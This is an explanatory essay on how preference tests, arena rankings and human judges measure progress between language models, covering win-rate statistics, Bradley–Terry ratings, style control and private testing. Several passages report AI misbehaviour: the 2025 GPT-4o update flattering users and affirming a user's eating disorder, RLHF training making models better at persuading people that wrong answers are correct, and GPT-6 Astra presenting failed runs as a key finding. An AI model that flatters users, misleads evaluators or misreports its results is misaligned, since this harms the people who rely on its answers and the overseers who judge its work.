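Asking a model the same questions at regular intervals detects changes more reliably than waiting for users to notice them. *ChatLog* (2023) did this with ChatGPT and found that its scores changed in steps. Its reading comprehension score, for example, fell from 58% in March to 48% in April. Overall performance then stayed stable until another shift between June and July, which suggests that OpenAI had updated the model twice. The false-alarm rate of such monitoring also has to be measured, because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found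 a single version did so 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. The paper also describes a 2026 test in which researchers examined ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### How to run a fair preference test

Preference tests usually report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one model's answer, but such tests are easy to run badly.

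A blind test must hide the models' names and randomise the order of their answers. If people tend to pick whichever answer they read first, a fixed order favours one model, while a random order spreads the advantage evenly. Even with the names hidden, someone who has used a chatbot daily for a year may recognise its emoji or bullet points and vote for the model they already like. A tester can ask both models for short, plain text to make them harder to recognise, but this removes part of what users get. The choice depends on whether the test is meant to compare the content of the answers or the whole product.

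The choice of prompts matters even more. If both models answer a prompt perfectly, people can only choose on style or at random. Prompts that are too easy to show a difference between the models therefore pull the win rate toward 50%, which is called a ceiling effect. Suppose people prefer a new model's answers 85% of the time on hard prompts but have no preference on easy ones. If 80% of the prompts are easy, the overall win rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 85% = 57%.

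The win rate also depends on how the tester counts ties. If 45 people prefer the new model, 35 prefer the old one and 20 see no difference, the new model's win rate is 45% of all votes, 56% if the tester leaves out the ties, and 55% if each tie counts as half a win. A published win rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states which method it used.

Finally, the test needs enough votes. The usual standard has two parts. If people really have no preference, the test should wrongly report one only 5% of the time (the significance level). If they do have a preference of a given size, the test should detect it 80% of the time (the power). For a true win rate p with ties left out, the number of votes needed is

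n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% standard. For a true win rate of 55%, the numerator is about 1.40 and the denominator is 0.05, so n is about 28 squared, or about 780.

| True win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 47 |

Halving the distance between the preference rate and 50% roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to detect the preference. A few dozen votes are enough to confirm a large preference, but the small preferences likely between neighbouring releases need hundreds or thousands.

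The formula assumes that every vote is independent. Ten votes from one person reflect the same tastes, so they carry less information than ten votes from different people. Similarly, a thousand people voting on one pair of answers can establish which of the two people prefer, but their votes give almost no evidence about which model people would prefer on another prompt.

### GPT-4o against GPT-5

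When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users called it cold and robotic. Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluations to AI labs, tested the complaint with 490 paid evaluators and 850 conversations. The evaluators wrote their own prompts on personal matters, such as sensitive advice, venting and casual conversation. They then saw answers from both models, labelled "Model A" and "Model B" in random order. They rated each on qualities such as tone, length and emotional intelligence, then chose between them.

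They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called 9% a tie. Surge describes this as "a clear preference" for GPT-4o in its conclusion, although it writes elsewhere that evaluators "slightly preferred" it. The arithmetic supports the weaker wording. The percentages correspond to about 408 votes against 366. If people had no preference, the difference between the two counts would typically be about the square root of their sum, so

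z = (408 − 366) / √(408 + 366) ≈ 1.5

The usual threshold for significance is a z of 1.96. A gap at least this large would appear about 13% of the time even if the evaluators had no preference. Rounding in the published percentages could raise z to about 1.8, which is still too low. The calculation also treats conversations as independent, but there were fewer evaluators than conversations, so some evaluators must have voted more than once. Accounting for that would probably weaken the result further.

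With ties left out, GPT-4o's win rate was 53%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 56%. The test rules out a strong preference for either model on these topics, a useful result given how angry the complaints were. Surge would have needed about 2,200 untied votes, nearly three times as many as it had, to confirm a true win rate of 53%.

Ratings of particular qualities separated the models better than the overall choice did. Evaluators marked 9% of GPT-4o's answers as at least somewhat sycophantic (excessively flattering or agreeable), compared with 2% of GPT-5's. With 850 conversations, that gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. They also found GPT-4o less robotic, though they flagged more than half of each model's answers as robotic. People noticed real differences in behaviour but disagreed about which they wanted. One evaluator felt that GPT-4o wrote like a friend who understood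 their feelings. Another, who asked about a lack of success in dating, preferred GPT-5 because it gave the practical advice they wanted.

Surge's prompts suited its question about personality. Surge deliberately left out science and advanced reasoning, so its result doesn't show whether GPT-5 could do harder work. The test also compared GPT-4o with the chat version of GPT-5 rather than the one that reasons at length.

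An anonymous developer put a test of the same two models on a public website, and VentureBeat described the test two weeks after the launch. Visitors voted on 5, 10 or 20 pairs of answers and then learned which model they had preferred. The developer used the version of GPT-5 that does not reason at length and told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise it would be "too easy to see which one is which". The prompts ranged from creative writing to technical problems.

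In these respects, the website controlled for style better than Surge did. But the only evidence of its results is the scores that visitors chose to post on social media. A slight majority of these visitors reported preferring GPT-5. Nobody knows how many others got the opposite result and didn't post it, and people may be more likely to post a result that surprises them or helps them win an argument. The developer's post had over 213,000 views, but a large audience doesn't correct for this selection bias.

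Each visitor's score is also less informative than it looks. A visitor with no preference who votes in five rounds will always get a winner, and 38% of the time that model will win by 4 to 1 or 5 to 0. Even over 20 rounds, one model needs at least 15 votes for the result to be significant at the 5% level. Many visitors were probably told that they preferred one model when they had effectively chosen at random.

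The two tests leaned in opposite directions, but this means little because Surge's gap could be chance and no reliable count supports the website's. Both results fit a nearly even split, with people who want warmth choosing GPT-4o and people who want directness choosing GPT-5. Preferences could also split evenly even if GPT-5 were much more capable. VentureBeat cites a coding benchmark on which GPT-5 scored 74.9% and GPT-4o 30.8%, but few visitors could have seen such a difference in short answers from a version that does not reason at length.

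### The win rates that developers publish

Developers run preference tests before a release and sometimes publish the results. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its "largest and best model for chat yet" and reported in *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) that human testers preferred it to GPT-4o on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries in three comparisons. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On GPT-4.5* (2025) that these win rates "are not actually that high". At a 57% win rate, testers chose the older model's answer, or possibly a tie, on about 43% of queries.

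Mowshowitz wanted to see the results with an "about the same" button, or without the questions that GPT-4o already answered about as well as possible. Either change would help show whether GPT-4.5 was slightly better on most prompts or much better on a few, since both can produce the same win rate. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many votes it collected or what it did with ties, so readers can't work out the uncertainty in the win rate.

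The benchmark results in the same announcement show larger gains. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, scores rose from 53.6% to 71.4% on a set of difficult science questions, from 9.3% to 36.7% on a mathematics competition, and from 38.2% to 62.5% on a test of factual questions. Testers who asked for help with an email or a recipe would have seen little of this improvement. The prompts may also have included hard questions, but a tester who does not know the answer to one may prefer a wrong answer that reads well.

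Another weakness of published win rates is that the developer chooses the prompts, the testers and the older model, and decides whether to publish at all. They are still better evidence than an unblinded impression, provided the testers did not know which model was which. But win rates of 57% for one release and 63% for another would not show that the second was the bigger advance unless the developer had used similar prompts and testers for both.

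### The GPT-4.5 poll

Andrej Karpathy ran a more public test when GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025. His first impression was that everything had become about 20% better, much as it had from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but without a single obvious leap. To illustrate this, he posted five prompts on X, each with one answer from GPT-4 and one from GPT-4.5, and asked people to vote for the better one. The answers were unlabeled, and he planned to reveal which model wrote each one after eight hours, according to the post quoted in Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an "odd" model, question its price*.

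Voters preferred GPT-4 to the newer GPT-4.5 on four of the five prompts. Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* gives GPT-4.5's share on the first three as 56%, 43% and 35%. Karpathy had thought GPT-4.5 was better on all five. According to TBPN Digest (2025), he attributed the disagreement to "high taste", an ability to appreciate things that casual users miss, such as a more sophisticated rhyme scheme.

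The poll can't support that explanation, though it may be true. Karpathy set up the pairs and knew which model had written each answer, so only the voters were judging blind. Mowshowitz tried the same pairs and agreed with the voters on all but one, although in three of them both answers seemed bad. Mowshowitz also asked Claude to guess which model had written each answer and pick the better one, and its replies were "pretty random". If people of taste could reliably see the difference, several of them should have been able to agree on the better answers without knowing which model wrote them.

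The poll doesn't show that people generally prefer GPT-4 either. With enough votes, a share of 35% is good evidence that people disliked that particular answer, but the poll used only five prompts, with one answer from each model. If each model were equally likely to win any given prompt, GPT-4.5 would win one or none of the five about 19% of the time. The prompts also all asked for humour or creative writing, where tastes differ widely and there is no correct answer. They could have revealed a large, obvious improvement in that kind of writing, but didn't. The poll didn't test science, mathematics or factual knowledge, where the benchmarks showed GPT-4.5's clearest gains over GPT-4o.

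One reader commenting on *On GPT-4.5* was most struck by how similar the answers in Karpathy's pairs were, and said both were usually bad in the same way. The reader recalled that when GPT-4 was released, it could seem deceptively like GPT-3.5 in ordinary use, but people who looked for differences quickly found puzzles and obscure questions that only GPT-4 got right, so seeing the improvement didn't require taste. The reader argued that if GPT-4.5 was a comparable advance, similar examples should have turned up.

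Another reader replied that people were comparing GPT-4.5 with the wrong model. OpenAI had improved GPT-4 several times since March 2023, so the GPT-4o people were using in 2025 was already well ahead of the original. The reader expected GPT-4.5's advantage over the original to be easy to find. A third reader disagreed and took the lack of a memorable jump as evidence that progress had slowed. A blind test could help settle this by comparing GPT-4.5 with both the original GPT-4 and GPT-4o on hard questions with known answers, which Karpathy's five prompts lacked.

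## Reading arena votes

Karpathy's poll used five prompts, while an arena runs the same kind of blind comparison continuously, on prompts that visitors write. The best-known arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, and a company called Arena now runs it. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes. Because old and new models share one scale, people may read the difference between their scores as the amount of progress between them.

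### From a vote to a rating

A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one of them or calls a tie, and the site then reveals the names. Averaging each model's win rate would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank players in sports. It gives each model i a strength θ and assumes that

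P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the capability index. A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, describe how Chatbot Arena turned these strengths into scores. It counted a tie as half a win for each model. It then multiplied the strengths by 400 and added a constant, chosen so that an older model called Mixtral 8x7B always scored 1,114. The scale works like chess ratings. A model that is D points ahead of another should win a share of

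1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 64%.

| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A lead that looks large in a ranking can reflect only a weak preference. For example, the 57% win rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o would correspond to a lead of about 50 points.

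The method can also estimate how two models compare when voters have never compared them directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. This assumes that voters' preferences fit a single ranking, which may not be true when voters want different things from different models.

A vote records which answer someone preferred but not by how much, so a rating gap doesn't measure the size of a capability difference. Suppose one new model is slightly more pleasant than the old one on every request and wins 60% of votes, which puts it 70 points ahead. Another new model solves the 10% of requests that the old model always failed, and voters can't tell the two apart on the other 90%. It wins all of the first group and half of the second, or 55% of votes, which puts it only 35 points ahead even though it is the more capable of the two new models.

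Easy prompts pull win rates toward 50%, which limits how large a rating gap can get. If voters have no preference on four-fifths of the prompts, a model can't lead its predecessor by more than about 70 rating points, even if it wins every vote on the rest.

### Anthropic's models in the ranking

Anthropic's larger Claude models illustrate this over several generations. The scores below come from the table Arena published on 18 November 2026, which leaves out ties, with the models matched by price and order. The table uses the version of each model that reasons before answering, where one exists. The earlier dates come from the models' version names, and the later ones mostly from Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which records when each model joined a ranking.

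| Model | Date | Score, with 95% interval | Opus 5.5's expected win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 1262 ± 5 | 82% |
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1417 ± 6 | 65% |
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1452 ± 5 | 60% |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 1485 ± 5 | 56% |
| Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | 1522 ± 4 | 51% |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 1519 ± 5 | 51% |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 1523 ± 5 | 50% |
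| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 1520 ± 7 | 51% |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 1526 ± 8 | – |

Arena scores rose by 260 points in the two years up to Opus 4.6, then by 4 points in the months between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5. If the errors in the two models' scores are independent, the 95% interval for the 4-point difference runs from about −5 to +13, so the votes don't show which model people prefer.

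Arena expresses this uncertainty as a rank spread. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, and its worst rank is one plus the number of models that might be ahead of it. Opus 5.5 ranked 4th on 18 November, with a spread from 3rd to 11th. The spreads of all five Anthropic models from Opus 4.6 onward overlap, so Arena counts them as tied.

Indexes built from test scores rank models from the same period differently than Arena's voters do. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that Opus 4.8 led a prominent intelligence index for about a week in mid-2026, until Fable 5 overtook it. In Arena's votes, Fable 5 is level with Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.8 is missing from November's top 15, which includes Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Opus 5 is also missing, although *Claude Debuts Another Opus* calls it better than Fable 5 at many tasks.

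The two kinds of ranking can put the same models in opposite orders. In version 4.0 of the index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.2 led with 51, followed by Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48. In Arena's ranking of 22 November, Gemini 3 Pro was 24th, Opus 4.5 was 47th and GPT-5.2 was 108th, though Arena ran GPT-5.2 with somewhat less reasoning than Artificial Analysis did.

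Easy prompts probably explain part of Anthropic's plateau, but they can't explain all of it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was 20 points ahead of Opus 5.5 on 22 November, so voters could still prefer one leading model to another. Counting only the votes on software prompts doesn't restore the expected order either. In Arena's (2026) software ranking from the same day, Opus 4.7 scored 1,540, Fable 5 1,538, Opus 4.6 1,537 and the newest, Opus 5.5, 1,534. These gaps are too small to show that people prefer the older models for software, but the scores don't reflect the progress that METR saw in Opus 5.5 when it asked models to design new tests of AI.

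### Length and formatting

In 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena noticed that GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high, and that Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that ran the site, attributed part of this to how the answers looked. GPT-4o mini's style won votes whether or not its content was better.

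Style control is the group's statistical correction. It adds the style of the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ · z)

Here z measures how much the answers differ in style, and γ measures how strongly that difference affects votes. For length, z is based on the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Twenty extra tokens (word fragments) therefore change z a lot when the answers are 20 and 40 tokens long, but hardly at all when they are 500 and 520. Because γ and θ are estimated together from the same votes, a model no longer gets credit in θ for wins explained by the length of its answers.

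LMSYS corrected its arena rankings for length, headers, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. LMSYS also ranked the models on hard prompts alone, which changed the rankings.

| Model | All prompts | All prompts, style control | Hard prompts | Hard prompts, style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
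| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Before LMSYS corrected for style, GPT-4o mini ranked one place above the August 2024 version of the full-sized GPT-4o, and afterwards it ranked five places below. When the ranking used only hard prompts, GPT-4o mini still tied with the larger model until LMSYS also corrected for style.

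Style control can overcorrect. LMSYS acknowledges that an answer to a reasoning question may be both longer and better because it works through the steps. Style control then removes some of the credit for the better answer. Only an experiment that varied length while keeping the content fixed could separate the effect of length from that of quality, and LMSYS said it hoped to run one.

Other habits can affect comparisons between generations in the same way. Arena later introduced a "sentiment control" after noticing that recent models were more emotionally expressive than their predecessors. If voters like expressiveness, newer models will gain points for it.

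Arena found two more biases when it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. According to its changelog, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same developer as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added both effects to its scoring formula in May 2026 to correct for them.

### Factual accuracy

Voters rarely check facts, so in July 2026 Arena began using AI search agents to estimate whether claims in the answers were true. The agents checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text comparisons and rated 87% of the claims true. A model's accuracy score was only weakly related to its preference score, and most of the top models ranked lower when accuracy was given more weight.

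Successive models often became more popular without becoming more accurate. Gemini 2.5 was still Google's most accurate series, although people preferred later ones. Among Anthropic's Opus models, no version between 4.5 and 4.8 was as accurate as 4.5. OpenAI was the only developer whose flagship models steadily improved on both measures.

Accuracy, like preference, is an incomplete measure of capability. A model can avoid false claims by saying very little, and Arena's accuracy score does not penalise this. Arena combines accuracy with preference, giving accuracy a default weight of 25%, so that a model that refuses to answer cannot reach the top. The search agents can also make mistakes, and they check only claims that can be looked up on the web. But the weak relation between accuracy and preference is good evidence that an answer can win an arena vote without being right.

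### Who votes, and on what

Rankings change most when the prompts and the voters both change. *Studying the Frontier*, by the company then called LMArena, compares the company's general ranking of December 2025 with one based only on the hardest prompts from expert users, applying style control to both.

The general ranking showed almost no difference between Opus 4.5, which scored 1,460, and xAI's Grok 4.1, which scored 1,465. That amounts to a 49% win rate for Opus 4.5. Experts favored Opus 4.5, which scored 1,545 in their ranking to Grok 4.1's 1,440, a win rate of 65%.

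Experts also separated OpenAI's generations more clearly. They rated its GPT-5 series and reasoning models 14 to 35 points higher than general users did, and its GPT-4 family 13 to 39 points lower. But experts didn't favor every newer model. Grok 4 gained 22 points with them, while its successor, Grok 4.1, lost 25.

The comparison can't show whether the experts or their prompts made the difference, because both changed at once. General users might have voted as the experts did if shown the same answers to those hard prompts. Either way, the size of the gap between two models depends heavily on whose requests the ranking includes, and the general ranking mostly reflects everyday chat.

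### Private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) is the most detailed criticism of the arena, based on data on 2 million votes and 243 models. The researchers found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model in the arena under false names, then released the one they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers acknowledge that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

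Picking the highest of many scores overstates a model's ability even when all the versions are equally good, because the highest score is usually a lucky one. If s is the standard error of each score, the best of 10 identical models scores on average about 1.5s too high, the best of 27 about 2s and the best of 50 about 2.2s. In Arena's current table, a model with 3,000 votes has an interval of about ±13, which makes s about 6.6. Luck alone would then add roughly 10, 13 and 15 points respectively.

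In its reply, Arena reached a similar figure of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said this advantage disappears as new people vote on the released model. Singh and colleagues had estimated much larger gains from a simulation, but their paper gives about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. The objection is fair, since a gain of 100 points from 10 versions would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than chance produces with thousands of votes.

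The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but the complaint was that a developer can keep the luckier score. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

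If the versions really differ, choosing the best one gives a lasting advantage. Arena regards this as a benefit, because its votes help developers find their best model. But the version that does best in the arena is the one that most pleases Arena's visitors, and it may not be the best at other things. Singh and colleagues found some support for this by training a model on varying amounts of arena data. With more arena data, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI judge marks ArenaHard, so the experiment didn't measure human votes.

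Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as its systems could handle, and that it published scores only for models the public could use. Willison was disappointed by the company's first response because it did not address the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide the losing scores. Arena did promise that if a developer tests more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score will be marked "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes.

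Uneven numbers of comparisons can also distort a new model's score. University of Michigan (2025) describes a study of ranking systems which found that the Bradley–Terry method was accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise, a newer model could appear stronger than it was. A successor's score is therefore least reliable in its first weeks, when most people look at it.

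### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the arena leaderboard. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were confused because they found it worse than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" in the arena but released a different version to the public, which was the one these users had tried.

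The arena's operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised its entry for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public version to the ranking and changed their rules.

The public version now ranks 260th, but many better models have appeared since, so a fairer comparison is with its 2024 predecessor, Llama 3.1 405B. On 18 November 2026, Maverick scored 1278 ± 6, and the predecessor's two entries scored 1286 ± 6 and 1282 ± 6. Voters showed no preference for the new generation. The puzzled users who had tried the public model judged it more accurately than anyone who relied on the ranking in the first days of April 2025, which made Maverick look like a major advance.

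### Removing two votes

Rankings can depend on very few votes, even when everyone follows the rules. Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to remove to change which model came first. Trying every combination would take too long, so they used an approximation to find the most influential votes, removed them and recalculated the ranking. In one set of Chatbot Arena data, removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed which model came first.

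The result shows that the top two models were practically tied. It doesn't mean that two random votes could decide a ranking, because the researchers chose the votes that would affect the ranking most. Larger gaps between models are harder to overturn. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test, were also harder to change, which the researchers think is because it uses expert judges and carefully written prompts.

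The finding mostly concerns first place, which is also what developers advertise. A developer can claim to have the new best model with a lead of one or two points, but a lead that small is no reason to think people prefer it to the previous leader. The 260-point gap between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4.6 is too large for this problem to apply.

### When users approved a worse model

User ratings can also mislead a developer about its own model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how ChatGPT wrote lines celebrating hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. OpenAI began to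 withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt slightly off", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, but none of the tests used to approve the release measured sycophancy. ISPR's *Perils of presence* recounts that OpenAI put the users' enthusiasm ahead of the testers' concerns.

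User ratings had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which reward answers that please people immediately. In its first explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The users in the trial may have reported their preferences accurately. Praise is pleasant in a single answer, and its drawbacks appear later, when someone acts on bad advice or realises that ChatGPT praises everything. Arena visitors also vote moments after reading an answer, so their votes miss the same drawbacks. OpenAI published no figures for the trial, so outsiders can't tell how strong the preference was.

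The expert testers had only an impression as evidence against the numbers, but in this case they were right. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a release, even when user ratings looked good.

### What votes can settle

With enough votes, an arena can show which of two models its visitors prefer on the prompts they bring. The preference is clear between distant generations. The original GPT-4 scored 1202 ± 7 in the table of 18 November 2026, more than 200 points below GPT-5, so visitors should prefer GPT-5's answers at least three times out of four.

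When models are closer, even which one ranks higher may change over time. GPT-5 took first place in every arena category when it came out in August 2025, as Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* noted. Many ChatGPT users were demanding GPT-4o back at the time, but blind voters seemed to disagree with them. By November 2026, however, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o ranked 101st and GPT-5 ranked 113th. The older model also ranked higher on software prompts, 128th to 144th, despite scoring less than half as much as GPT-5 on the coding benchmark that VentureBeat cited. New votes, new kinds of prompts and Arena's corrections to its formula could each have contributed to the reversal.

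An arena rating converts only into the share of people who preferred a model's answer, so no number of votes would show how much more GPT-5 can do than an earlier model. Measuring that takes hard tasks and a judge who can tell whether the results are right.

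## Choosing judges who can see the difference

Comparing two models reveals little about their difference in capability when both already answer the prompts well. Harder prompts can reveal more, but the judge may not be able to tell a correct answer from a wrong one that sounds plausible.

Both problems apply to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, wrote that it would not be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for "a thousand household uses", and recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found that the model is still much worse than people in some areas, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts, which makes its weaknesses harder to describe. A judge who has learned to catch invented facts may therefore miss these weaknesses.

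A short formula shows how the two ceilings combine. Suppose the new model's answer is better on a share d of the prompts, and the two models are equally good on the rest, where the judge picks at random. If the judge recognises a better answer with probability q, the new model's win rate is

½ + d · (q − ½).

Easy prompts make d small, and a judge who doesn't understand the material well enough has a q close to one half. The last column below gives the number of votes needed to detect the preference at 5% significance and 80% power, as before.

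| Prompts where the new model is better (d) | Judge picks the better answer (q) | Win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54% | 50.8% | about 31,000 |
| 20% | 85% | 57% | about 400 |
| 80% | 54% | 53.2% | about 1,900 |
| 80% | 85% | 78% | about 23 |

More votes can make up for a weak judge, but not for one who is only guessing. If judges find wrong answers more persuasive, more votes do harm. With d at 80% and q at 45%, the better model wins only 46% of the time, and anyone reading a large enough poll would be very confident that it is worse.

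### Spotting generated images

Research on AI-generated images shows judges nearing the limit of what they can distinguish. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports that US adults identified images from early versions of Midjourney, an image generator, about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for models released since 2025. Guessing would give 50%, so their advantage over guessing fell from about 21 points to 4. Even a much better generator could lower accuracy by at most 4 more points, and after that the test couldn't distinguish any generator from its successor.

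*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports the same 54% accuracy for 165 people judging deliberately difficult Midjourney images, and they improved little with repeated attempts. People don't seem to know how weak they are at this. In Verasight's summer 2025 survey of 1,509 US adults, *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content*, 57% were at least somewhat confident that they could recognise AI-generated text, images or video.

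Training helps somewhat. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, 32 intelligence analysts judged whether images were real or AI-generated before and after a 30-minute lesson. Their accuracy rose by 9 points, mostly because they got 14 points better at recognising real images. Assuming half the images were real, they got only about 4 points better at recognising generated ones.

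Detecting AI-generated images is only an analogy for judging language models. An image generator achieves one of its aims when people can't tell its pictures from photographs, but a medical answer can be wrong even if people can't tell it from a correct one. Judging whether one picture is real also differs from comparing two generators, since someone might easily prefer one generator's pictures while failing to recognise either's as AI-generated. The clues that a picture is fake are in the picture itself, while checking a hard answer usually takes knowledge that the answer doesn't contain.

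Better generators may not fully explain the fall from 71% to 54%. Groh (2025) collected 749,828 judgments from 50,444 people and found that accuracy depended on how complex the scene was, how long the image stayed on screen and whether a person had selected the generated images. A tester who changed any of these between generations would change the score even if the generators were equally good.

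### Style mistaken for ability

A 2023 study clearly showed the limits of judges' ability to compare language models. At the time, many groups were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to copy its abilities cheaply. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained a range of these imitators and paid crowd workers to compare them blind with ChatGPT. The workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But in automatic tests on tasks that the copied answers did not cover well, the imitators had closed little or none of the gap between the original small model and ChatGPT. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without gaining its knowledge.

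Hiding the models' names did not help here, because the answers themselves were misleading. If the imitator had been the successor to the untrained small model, the same workers would have reported a huge advance, even though most of the improvement would have been in presentation.

Training can make the judge's job even harder. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve of. People had between three and ten minutes to judge whether answers from the same model, before and after this training, were correct. The trained model was no better at the tasks, but it persuaded people more often that its answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts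 and by 18 on programming problems.

These results cover only two kinds of task and one training method, and the judges had little time. They would have caught more errors with an afternoon and a debugger. But few users spend even ten minutes checking an answer, and a developer that trains each new model partly on people's approval could lower q from one generation to the next, which would lead judges to see progress where there was none.

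The research agenda *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists the fallibility of crowdsourced human evaluation among the things that confound tests of language models. Consistent with this, Arena's later fact-checks showed that voters' preferences were only weakly related to accuracy.

More recent examples involve work that looks finished. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho, a researcher there, describes trying to hand over parts of the job to AI in February 2026. Ho asked Claude Code to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty adjustable settings. The new site worked and had graphs, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. A visitor who had never seen the original would have had no reason to doubt them. Ho also asked Claude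 Opus 4.5 for an article, which looked all right on the surface. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again.

A similar mistake turned up in October with a much stronger model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader has to know how such experiments go wrong to catch that mistake.

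### Guessing the rest from a few answers

Even a judge who marks answers without error sees only some of a model's answers and has to guess how it would do on other questions. Vafa and colleagues, who measured such guesses in a survey, call the way people make them the human generalization function. It turns b(x | f), a person's estimate of the chance that model f answers question x correctly, into b(x | x′, f), the estimate after seeing the model's answer to another question, x′. For example, someone who sees a model answer college physics questions correctly may expect it to manage elementary mathematics but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

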